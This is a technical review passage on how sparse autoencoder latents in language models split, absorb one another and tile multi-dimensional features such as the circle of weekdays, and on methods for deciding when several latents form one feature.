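An example from the review shows why the second level must specify the type of decoder. Two features, each independently equal to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, share one dimension as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. No linear decoder can explain more than half of the variance of either feature, so a researcher using a linear probe might conclude that the network barely represents them. A decoder that sets negative values to zero makes a mistake only when both features are active, so it explains a proportion 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance, which is about 99 per cent when *p* is 0.01.

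A result that satisfies one level does not necessarily satisfy the levels below it. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature's value can be decodable when its direction is not identifiable, and that a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the computation. An end-to-end SAE aims at the fourth level, and success there does not establish the sixth. The direction Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's block of neurons changed the output as intended, but it does not satisfy the fifth level because the change didn't pass through the pathway the model normally uses.

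A claim that two features are the same should also specify the level at which they are the same. Two latents that predict equally well whether a text is in French are interchangeable for someone building a language detector. But a researcher who claims they are one feature in the model's computation should be able to predict the effect of replacing one with the other in an untested kind of prompt.

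## Deciding when split latents are one feature

When a larger SAE splits a smaller SAE's latent into several, researchers have to decide whether the new latents are one feature. The network may make distinctions that the smaller SAE missed, or the larger SAE may have divided something that the network uses as a single unit. Training can produce the same latents in either case, so researchers can't tell which is true from the latents alone.

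### One latent becomes several

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for it in their SAE with 512 latents, three in the one with 4,096, and many more in the one with 16,384. The single latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. Of the three, one fired more on letters and another more on digits, but the third had no obvious pattern. Its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, suggested that it fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

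The letter and digit latents support mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives much less support to digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokeniser, which merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. Distinguishing the two latents therefore helps predict the next token, even if "base64" describes both.

The best-known split is in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so a larger SAE can add subjects as well as subdivide them.

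Whether a concept gets its own latent depends partly on how often it appears in the text. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had an even chance of having a latent when it appeared about once in every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of latents that ever fire. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Several broader latents can together identify something that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would be enough to identify New York City.

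*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines a split as a case where the inputs that activate the broad latent are approximately the union of those that activate the narrower ones, and the narrower latents hardly overlap. Real splits are often messier than this. Bricken and colleagues found that latents could split and merge between one dictionary size and the next, so the finer latents do not form a clean hierarchy.

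### Why sparsity rewards finer latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to that used for the eggs and cubes to SAEs of different sizes. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for any object. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The L1 penalty again falls from 2 to 1.41, although the nine latents represent nothing new.

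The reduction in the sparsity penalty grows with the number of properties. For four properties with three values each, an SAE can use 12 latents, one per value, with a penalty of 4, or 81 latents, one per combination, with a penalty of 2. An SAE with 50 latents has too few to represent all 81 combinations separately, which is one reason composite latents become more common as dictionaries grow.

The sparsity penalty can also make a general latent disappear. Suppose that a comma produces the activation **p** + **c**, where **p** is a unit vector for punctuation and **c** is a perpendicular unit vector for commas. Separate latents for the two add 2 to the penalty, while a single latent along **p** + **c** adds only 1.41. Once every punctuation mark has such a latent, the general one is no longer needed to reconstruct the activations. The network may still use **p**, but the SAE now represents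 it only as a component of each specific latent.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for two latents. If a shared component has strength *z*₁ and a perpendicular one has strength *z*₂, merging them changes the L1 penalty from *z*₁ + *z*₂ to √(*z*₁² + *z*₂²), which is always smaller. Top-k SAEs have no L1 penalty, but merging frees one of the *k* places for another latent, so their training also favors merging.

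Splitting a latent does not always lower the sparsity penalty. If the two new latents point in the same direction and only one is active at a time, at the original strength, the penalty is unchanged. Any reduction comes from giving each new latent its own mixture of directions.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of atomic features, which do not break down into other features. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

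To test completeness, they stitched SAEs together by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, they call it *novel*, because it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and the stitched SAE now includes it twice. They call this latent a *reconstruction latent*, and when they add it, they remove its counterparts from the smaller SAE.

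Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified the latents by decoder direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose these thresholds after looking at how similarity related to the change in error. When they compared the GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one were novel. One of these fires on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

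The smaller SAE was missing information, but most of the larger one's latents represented information the smaller one already captured. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) summarise the finding in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* as one novel latent in three when a dictionary doubles in size. Adding novel latents increased the number active at once, and swapping in reconstruction latents usually reduced it. Across the full range of GPT-2 SAEs, the dictionary grew 128-fold, but the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44.

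A similarity threshold can misclassify latents that combine several directions. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the GPT-2 threshold, so it counts as a reconstruction latent. With three perpendicular directions, the similarity falls to 0.58 and the latent counts as novel, even if the smaller SAE contains all three. The share of novel latents is therefore approximate, although the measured improvement in error doesn't depend on the threshold alone.

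To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for "Rugby" included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

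The decompositions are good evidence that many latents have related parts, but they don't show that "Einstein" is only a combination of such parts. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. Researchers could test this by removing only this remainder from the model's activations and then asking the model about relativity. The meta-latents may not be atomic either. They come from another sparse dictionary whose size researchers chose, and they closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

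### Absorption

A general latent can also remain after a split but fail to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first produced it in a toy setting with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both directions.

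The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B when the model was asked for the first letters of words. One SAE had a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short", and a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

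Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating what remained had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the latent carried information about the first letter as well as the word. For this task, "starts with S" looks like one direction that the SAE has spread over many latents, and exceptions such as "short" don't show up in the main latent's list of examples.

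Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure counts a case only when all the main latents are inactive and a single other latent dominates the effect, so it probably misses some cases. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. Shi and colleagues raise a different concern, that absorption rates compare an SAE with probe directions and not with the model's own units. A dictionary could differ from the probe and still describe the model correctly. The ablation rules this out for "short", but not for every word in the statistics.

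Chanin and colleagues describe an SAE with separate latents for tokens starting with upper-case and lower-case L. They do not treat every such split as a fault, and note that one latent or two may be more useful depending on the context. To detect splits, they train a probe on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of the split. This test shows that both latents help identify the letter, but not whether the network uses them differently.

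### One binary property, ten latents

Some splits have no evident meaning. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) returned to GPT-2's task with the two names. The names can appear in only two orders, but in one attention head, SAEs trained on the task's sentences split name order into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of examples with the same name order, and these sets hardly overlapped. The researchers could find no clear meaning for the latents.

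They also used labels to build a dictionary, averaging the activations for each order of the names and subtracting the overall average. Replacing one of these vectors with the other changed which order the model's later components used. Across the properties and parts of the model they tested, these edits agreed with a full replacement of the relevant activations more than 80 per cent of the time. Editing with SAE latents required changing more latents and was less successful. On this task, the ten latents behave like parts of one distinction.

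SAEs with different random seeds or training sets found similar fragments more often than chance would predict. In a toy model with two round clouds of points, a randomly initialised SAE with enough latents had a lower loss than an SAE with one latent per cloud, whatever the strength of the L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. Presumably the extra latents help to reconstruct variation within each cloud. Makelov and colleagues caution that the fragments don't necessarily mean the SAE has failed, since the binary property may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations.

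### Similar in direction, different in use

Whether the latents from a split look alike depends on the measure of similarity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions. Activation similarity is high when two latents fire strongly on the same inputs. Causal similarity compares how removing each latent changes the output, averaged over inputs. They prove that even SAEs with perfect reconstruction can contain a pair of latents with a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse.

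A clean split is an example of the first kind of disagreement. If two latents share a direction but never fire together, their activation similarity is 0. Their causal similarity is also 0, because at least one of them is inactive on every input, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing. But the two latents could still have exactly the same effect whenever they fire, so a causal similarity of 0 is not evidence that they have different roles.

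Exchanging the latents is a better test. For the base64 pair, researchers could remove the digit latent's contribution from a token and add the letter latent's at the same strength. If the model then gives digits a higher probability, the latents differ in their effect on digit prediction. If it still predicts base64 text, they are interchangeable in their effect on that broader prediction. Shi and colleagues also call for causal tests of whether split latents have distinct roles. They could find no study that had established this for one split reported in GPT-2 Small.

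Suvorikova and colleagues match latents by fractions instead of deciding yes or no for each pair. They weight each latent by its energy, the average of its squared activation, and assign the energy of one dictionary to the other so that similar latents are matched as closely as possible overall. If a latent splits cleanly into two pieces with 64 and 36 per cent of its energy, its activation similarities with them are 0.8 and 0.6, and the method assigns 64 per cent of its energy to the first and 36 per cent to the second. In an idealised case of absorption, the general latent's energy divides between its successor and the specific latent that took over the exceptions. These results hold for small, isolated groups of latents. In a full dictionary, other latents also affect how the energy is assigned, so the fractions are harder to interpret.

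### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, use their nested dictionaries to keep general latents. Bussmann and colleagues choose sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ and require the first *m*₁ latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first *m*₂, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

‖**x** − **x̂**(first *m*₁)‖² + ‖**x** − **x̂**(first *m*₂)‖² + … + ‖**x** − **x̂**(all *m*ₙ)‖²

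The punctuation example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains the punctuation latent but not the comma latent. If the punctuation latent fires on a comma, the inner dictionary misses only **c**, for an error of 1. If the comma latent has absorbed that case, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing, for an error of 2. Absorption would reduce an L1 penalty by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, so it would lower the total loss only if λ were above about 1.7.

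Real SAEs seem to benefit in the same way. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the one for female words no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and that their latents worked better for detecting or erasing concepts, though the SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately.

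A Matryoshka SAE builds in the rule that a general feature and a specific one are distinct if the general one is useful in a smaller dictionary. The researcher chooses the sizes of those dictionaries, which can affect what features the SAE learns. With three colours and three shapes, an inner dictionary of six latents has too few to give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so training favours separate latents for colours and shapes. An inner dictionary of nine could learn the combinations instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

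### A penalty for inconsistent latents

The method of Jin and colleagues, C²R, discourages an SAE from using different latents for the same thing on different inputs. For each latent *i*, it finds the latent *j* with the most similar decoder direction and adds the penalty

ρ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖),

where ρ is their cosine similarity, or 0 if that is negative, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent *i*'s squared activations over a batch of inputs. Suppose that a feature is present at strength 1 on four tokens. One latent that fires on all four has a norm of √4 = 2. Two latents that fire on two tokens each have norms that add up to √2 + √2 = 2.83. The L1 cost is 4 in both cases, so only the new penalty favours the single latent.

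Jin and colleagues compared this with three other SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Batch Top-k, the baseline, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, and OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions. The table gives averages over five training runs. Overlap is each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent, averaged over all latents. The last column measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output, with a maximum of 1.

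| SAE | Absorption rate | Overlap | Latents per first letter | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Top-k | 0.191 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

The reduction in absorption is large, but the evidence on splitting is weak. There are only 26 letters, so the scores of 1.10 and 1.04 correspond to about 28.5 and 27 latents, and their margins of error overlap. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, all four SAEs had the same splitting score.

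C²R treats latents as the same feature to the extent that their directions agree. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions. The base64 latents for letters and digits would be at risk of this, because they support mostly the same tokens and differ in one useful respect. Squaring the cosine similarity limits the suppression, since a similarity of 0.1 gives a weight of only 0.01. When the researchers removed this weighting, the output score fell to 0.844.

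### Supernodes

Researchers can also group latents without changing the dictionary. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. These graphs can contain many latents with similar meanings, so the researchers combine those with similar roles into *supernodes*. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they grouped several latents related to Texas. Suppressing this group weakened the answer "Austin", and replacing it with a group of California latents changed the answer to "Sacramento".

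Latents can be grouped together if they do the same job on the prompt under study. One might respond to Texan politics and another to Texan geography, but the difference doesn't matter if both only help to identify the state. This seems the right standard for explaining a particular answer, and it handles splits that have no clear meaning. But grouping latents by hand is laborious, and two researchers could group them differently. The intervention tests the whole group at once, so an irrelevant member might go unnoticed. Latents that do the same job on the Dallas prompt may also do different jobs on a question about Texan music.

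### Is there one correct decomposition?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary would represent each cluster with a broader latent. If so, researchers need not worry much about choosing the right dictionary size, because the coarse latents would approximate the same set.

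Some splits fit this picture well. Small dictionaries contained latents that fired on one token, such as a P at the start of a word, wherever it appeared. Bricken and colleagues found this strange, because the model can learn what usually follows a token without using that layer. Larger dictionaries contained many latents for P, which fired in different contexts and had different effects on the output. Here the finer description explains why the network would devote capacity to the letter.

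The conjecture also predicts that splitting eventually stops, with larger dictionaries adding only unused or duplicate latents. Nobody has clearly observed this. About 65 per cent of the latents in the 34-million SAE never fired in a large sample, but Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce that number. The missing London boroughs also show that there was still more for the dictionary to represent. Even if splitting did stop, the result would be ambiguous, since the SAE's training text might contain no further distinctions.

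Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Williams and colleagues go further and argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes a unique decomposition. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that researchers may need several overlapping models for different aims, such as controlling a model's output or detecting deception.

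Sparsity favours composite latents regardless of which units the network computes with. The results on stitching and meta-SAEs are therefore stronger evidence against SAEs as a way of finding atoms than against the existence of atoms. Matryoshka SAEs recover more of the general features because they use a different loss, so at least some disagreements between dictionaries come from the training method. Defenders of a unique decomposition can reasonably ask for a better method before giving up their view.

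They would also need a criterion independent of the method, such as whether effects add up. Suppose a latent for "the" in technical writing raises the score of "dataset" by 1, and a latent for machine learning raises it by 2. If a latent for "the" in machine-learning text raises the score by 3, the two broader features explain the effect, but if it raises the score by 6, they explain only part of it. If several unrelated methods recovered the same units, and those units predicted effects in this way across many prompts, that would be strong evidence for a privileged decomposition.

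Pluralists would gain support if different tasks still required different units after researchers removed the artefacts of training. A network could easily work like this. One later circuit might respond to red things of any shape, while another responds only to red triangles. "Red triangle" would be a compound for the first circuit and a unit for the second, and a complete account would need both descriptions. As with the eggs and cubes, though, two decompositions can't both be right if they predict different results for the same test.

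### Does choosing by purpose make claims arbitrary?

A researcher's purpose determines which inputs and effects matter, and which differences are small enough to ignore. For example, someone studying spelling can treat the latents for upper-case and lower-case L as one feature if exchanging them leaves the model's answers about first letters unchanged. Someone studying capitalisation would check whether the exchange changes the capitals in the model's output. The two researchers may count differently, but either could be wrong, because their purposes don't determine how the network behaves.

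The choice becomes arbitrary if researchers make it after seeing the results. With SAEs of ten sizes, they could probably find one latent that seems to match almost any concept. They should therefore state their purpose before choosing, test the chosen latents on new inputs, and check whether the conclusion holds in the next smaller and larger dictionaries. A latent that detects deception at one size might miss some cases at the next, as the latent for female words missed "Lily". Anyone using it as a monitor should then add the latents that absorbed those cases, or train a probe instead.

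## Recognising a feature that needs several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. We could count seven features (the days), two (the coordinates of the plane that contains the circle) or one (the day of the week).

Two features is the hardest count to defend for a circle, because nothing about the circle determines where to draw the axes. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows this for a dictionary whose units are small groups of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates within a group, in the encoder and decoder together, leaves the group's subspace, its strength and the reconstruction unchanged. One pair of axes would be special only if a later layer read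 one of those axes separately.

### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for whether a feature with several dimensions is just a bundle of simpler ones. A feature is *reducible* if we can shift and rotate its coordinates so that they split into two parts, **a** and **b**, that meet at least one of these conditions:

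- *Separable*: **a** and **b** are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are.
- *Mixture*: on some inputs **b** stays at zero and only **a** varies, so those inputs need fewer dimensions. If each breed of dog has its own direction, for example, a poodle leaves the other breeds' directions at zero.

Any other feature is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

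S(**f**) = min I(**a**; **b**)

M(**f**) = max P( |**v**·**f** + c| < ε√E[(**v**·**f** + c)²] )

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. In a plane, the mixture index M is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line, and ε sets the width of the band. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. The table gives both indices for simple arrangements of equally likely points, with ε = 0.1.

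| Points | S (bits) | M |
|---|---|---|
| Filled square | 0 | 0.11 |
| Four corners of a square | 0 | 0.50 |
| Seven evenly spaced points on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Whole circle | no upper limit | 0.22 |

The four corners are the red and blue eggs and cubes. With the axes along colour and shape, neither coordinate carries information about the other, so the plane reduces to two features. The seven points for the days of the week don't reduce this way. If Monday lies on the horizontal axis, the vertical coordinate identifies the day, and the horizontal one narrows it down to at most two days, such as Tuesday and Sunday. The coordinates therefore share 1.95 bits of information, and no other rotation lowers that amount.

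On a strict reading of the definition, though, even the seven points for the days are a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. Only the whole circle is irreducible on this reading, so it matters whether the network ever uses the arcs between the days.

To find such features without choosing a concept in advance, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder directions. They ranked the clusters by a combination of the two indices. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. They also inspected about 500 of these clusters by eye, and about 2,000 from the larger model Mistral 7B, but found few other clear cases. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

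The definition is purely statistical, so whether a feature counts as needing several dimensions depends on the domain. On a list of real cities, latitude and longitude are not quite independent because cities are on land, so their separability index would be above zero even if the network handled them separately.

### Tiling a circle

Each latent in an ordinary SAE represents a single direction, so the SAE needs several latents to represent a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. As the number of latents grew, each one fired on a shorter arc, an arrangement they call *tiling*.

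The L1 penalty explains why this pays. Suppose that *n* latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and that the SAE rebuilds every point exactly from the two nearest latents. The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

(*n*/π) tan(π/*n*),

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. The circle is the same in all three cases.

Tiling also uses up latents that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of allocating *N* latents among features. If feature *i* is present with probability *pᵢ* and gets *nᵢ* latents, the expected loss is

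*p*₁L₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂L₂(*n*₂) + …

If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough for each, and the best SAE covers the *N* most common features. But a curve can go on reducing the loss as it gets more latents. Suppose that the probability of the *i*th most common feature falls as *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β. When β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. When β is smaller, it grows only as

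*N*^((1+β)/(1+α)).

When α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because so many of the latents went to a single common manifold.

Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine whether real SAEs are in this regime. Their best evidence against it comes from toy manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, where SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Real features probably vary like this too. The weekday activations in GPT-2 differ in intensity, which makes their overall shape more like a cone than a circle. Heavy tiling would also produce many latents with nearly parallel neighbours, but SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had few.

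So if a large dictionary contains many more latents for dates than a small one, it may distinguish more kinds of date, or it may just divide the same curve into shorter arcs.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked whether an SAE could represent a whole curve with a small, fixed group of latents. In their working model, the *additive mixture of manifolds*, an activation is

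**x** = **f**₁(*m*₁) + **f**₂(*m*₂) + …

The sum covers only the few concepts present in the input. Each *mᵢ* is a position on a concept's manifold, and **f**ᵢ maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model is the linear representation hypothesis.

The number of latents a manifold needs depends on *k*, the dimension of the flat space that contains it. One number specifies a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so *k* is 2. One number also specifies a position on a helix, but its *k* is 3. An SAE *captures* a manifold at precision ε if one fixed group of at most *k* latents reconstructs every point on it to within ε.

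Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions:

1. Some *k* latents in the dictionary span exactly the space that contains the manifold.
2. No two decoder directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity, ignoring sign, above some μ that is less than 1/(2*k* − 1). The limit is ⅓ for a circle and ⅕ for a helix.
3. The SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with a small error. The error of the capture is then at most a constant multiple of this.

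These conditions are hard to meet. The first assumes that training has already found the right latents. The second fails for a tiled circle, where with 24 latents, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. It probably fails for most real dictionaries too, since the average overlap in Jin and colleagues' Batch Top-k SAEs was about the limit for a circle. The proof also assumes an idealised procedure for choosing latents, which a trained encoder may not match.

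The L1 penalty also discourages capture. Latent activations can't be negative, so two latents can cover a circle only if the SAE's offset shifts it. This happened when Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with just two latents on a circle. With that shift, two perpendicular latents have activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, so the average penalty is 2, about twice that of fine tiling.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that can occur when an SAE has more latents than it needs for a manifold. In *shattering*, each latent fires on its own stretch of the manifold and rarely overlaps with the others, much as cells in a rat's hippocampus fire in different parts of a maze. In *dilution*, several latents fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The reconstruction can be accurate in both cases, but dilution is harder to interpret because the latents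 neither form a compact group nor divide the manifold cleanly into parts.

### Known shapes and real concepts

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known answers. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained Top-k SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number active at once from 3 to 25. To score how well an SAE captured a shape, they chose the latents whose directions best fitted it, as many as the shape's *k*, and measured how much of the shape these latents could rebuild alone.

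When few latents were active, different shapes had to share them, and when many were active, redundant latents fired at every point, which is dilution. Capture was best in between, but the best number of active latents depended on the measure. The capture score peaked near four, while latents grouped most clearly by shape at about 8 to 16. The higher range fits the geometry better, since spanning four of the shapes takes 10.5 latents on average.

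Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined nine concepts, including colours, ages, temperatures, years and days. None of the SAEs captured the concepts compactly. The share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed *k*, so they classify these SAEs as diluted. For years, some latents fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Anyone inspecting one of these latents alone would see an odd set of dates and could easily miss the curve.

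### Grouping latents by co-activation

If a feature is spread over many latents, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent is active (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(**s**) ∝ exp( Σ Jₐᵦ*s*ₐ*s*ᵦ + Σ *h*ₐ*s*ₐ )

The first sum covers every pair of latents. The number *h*ₐ accounts for how often latent *a* fires. The coupling Jₐᵦ is positive if two latents fire together more often than expected given all the other latents, and negative if they do so less often. This helps remove indirect associations. For example, latents for penalties and for goalkeepers may be correlated only because both fire in texts about football, and their coupling can be near zero once the model includes a latent for football.

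The signs of the couplings also help to distinguish the regimes. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs of latents in a group. The average is close to 1 for a captured manifold, whose latents all fire together, and close to −1 for a shattered one. If seven latents each fired for a different day of the week, all 21 couplings would be negative. An average near 0 in a large group indicates dilution.

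A negative coupling between two latents doesn't establish that they belong to the same feature. "Monday" and "Paris" latents also exclude each other, because no token is both words. Negative couplings are also hard to detect. If two latents each fire on one token in a thousand, they would coincide by chance on only one token in a million, so showing that they avoid each other takes a great deal of text. Bhalla and colleagues therefore also check that a group's activations vary mainly along a few dimensions.

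One study compared five ways of measuring how closely latents are related, using three latents each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the concepts best, while cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to separate them. However, nine latents are a small sample, and Engels and colleagues did find the days of the week using cosine similarity. Both results make sense geometrically. Seven latents spaced evenly around a circle each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so a threshold of 0.5 links them all in a chain. If two perpendicular latents capture the circle instead, their similarity is 0 and the same threshold would separate them.

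The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

Grouping by co-activation becomes less reliable when different concepts often occur together. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) scored how much an SAE recovered of each of 128 known shapes, with 1 being perfect. Single latents scored 0.36. Two methods of grouping latents raised this to 0.60 and 0.65 when the shapes occurred independently, but only to 0.41 and 0.59 when some tended to occur together.

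They compared these with a block-sparse featurizer, introduced in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), whose basic unit is a block of several directions that switch on together. It scored 0.77 in both conditions, so building the groups into the dictionary works better than assembling them afterwards. But it divided some shapes between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when the number of blocks equalled the number of shapes, so a block, like a latent, is not by definition a feature.

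### A procedure for deciding

To decide whether a set of latents forms one feature, researchers can combine four checks:

1. *Co-activation.* Look for latents that fire together, or avoid each other, more than their frequencies and the other latents explain. This produces candidates and proves little alone.
2. *Shared span.* Rebuild the activations from the candidate group only. If a dozen latents produce points that lie almost entirely in a plane, they probably describe one object. Then compute the separability and mixture indices, because latents for latitude and longitude could pass this check while remaining two features.
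3. *Smooth variation.* Vary the concept in small steps and plot each latent's activity. Latents that tile a curve should rise and fall over neighbouring, overlapping ranges.
4. *Steering along the curve.* Move the activation from one value to another along the curve, and check that the output passes through the values in between. Compare this with moving in a straight line.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues ran the last check on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Steering in a straight line often made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and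 sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, so it is far from the activations for any day.

This is good evidence that the circle matters as a whole, at least near the output. The distance between two days along the curve also had a correlation of 0.99 with the distance between the model's answers, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distance.

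### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve through seven points, one for each day of the week, includes infinitely many unobserved points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether those unobserved points are meaningful in Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered at layer 28, the output changed fairly smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found, but at layer 2 it barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Steering at late layers may look smooth only because few layers remain to process the difference.

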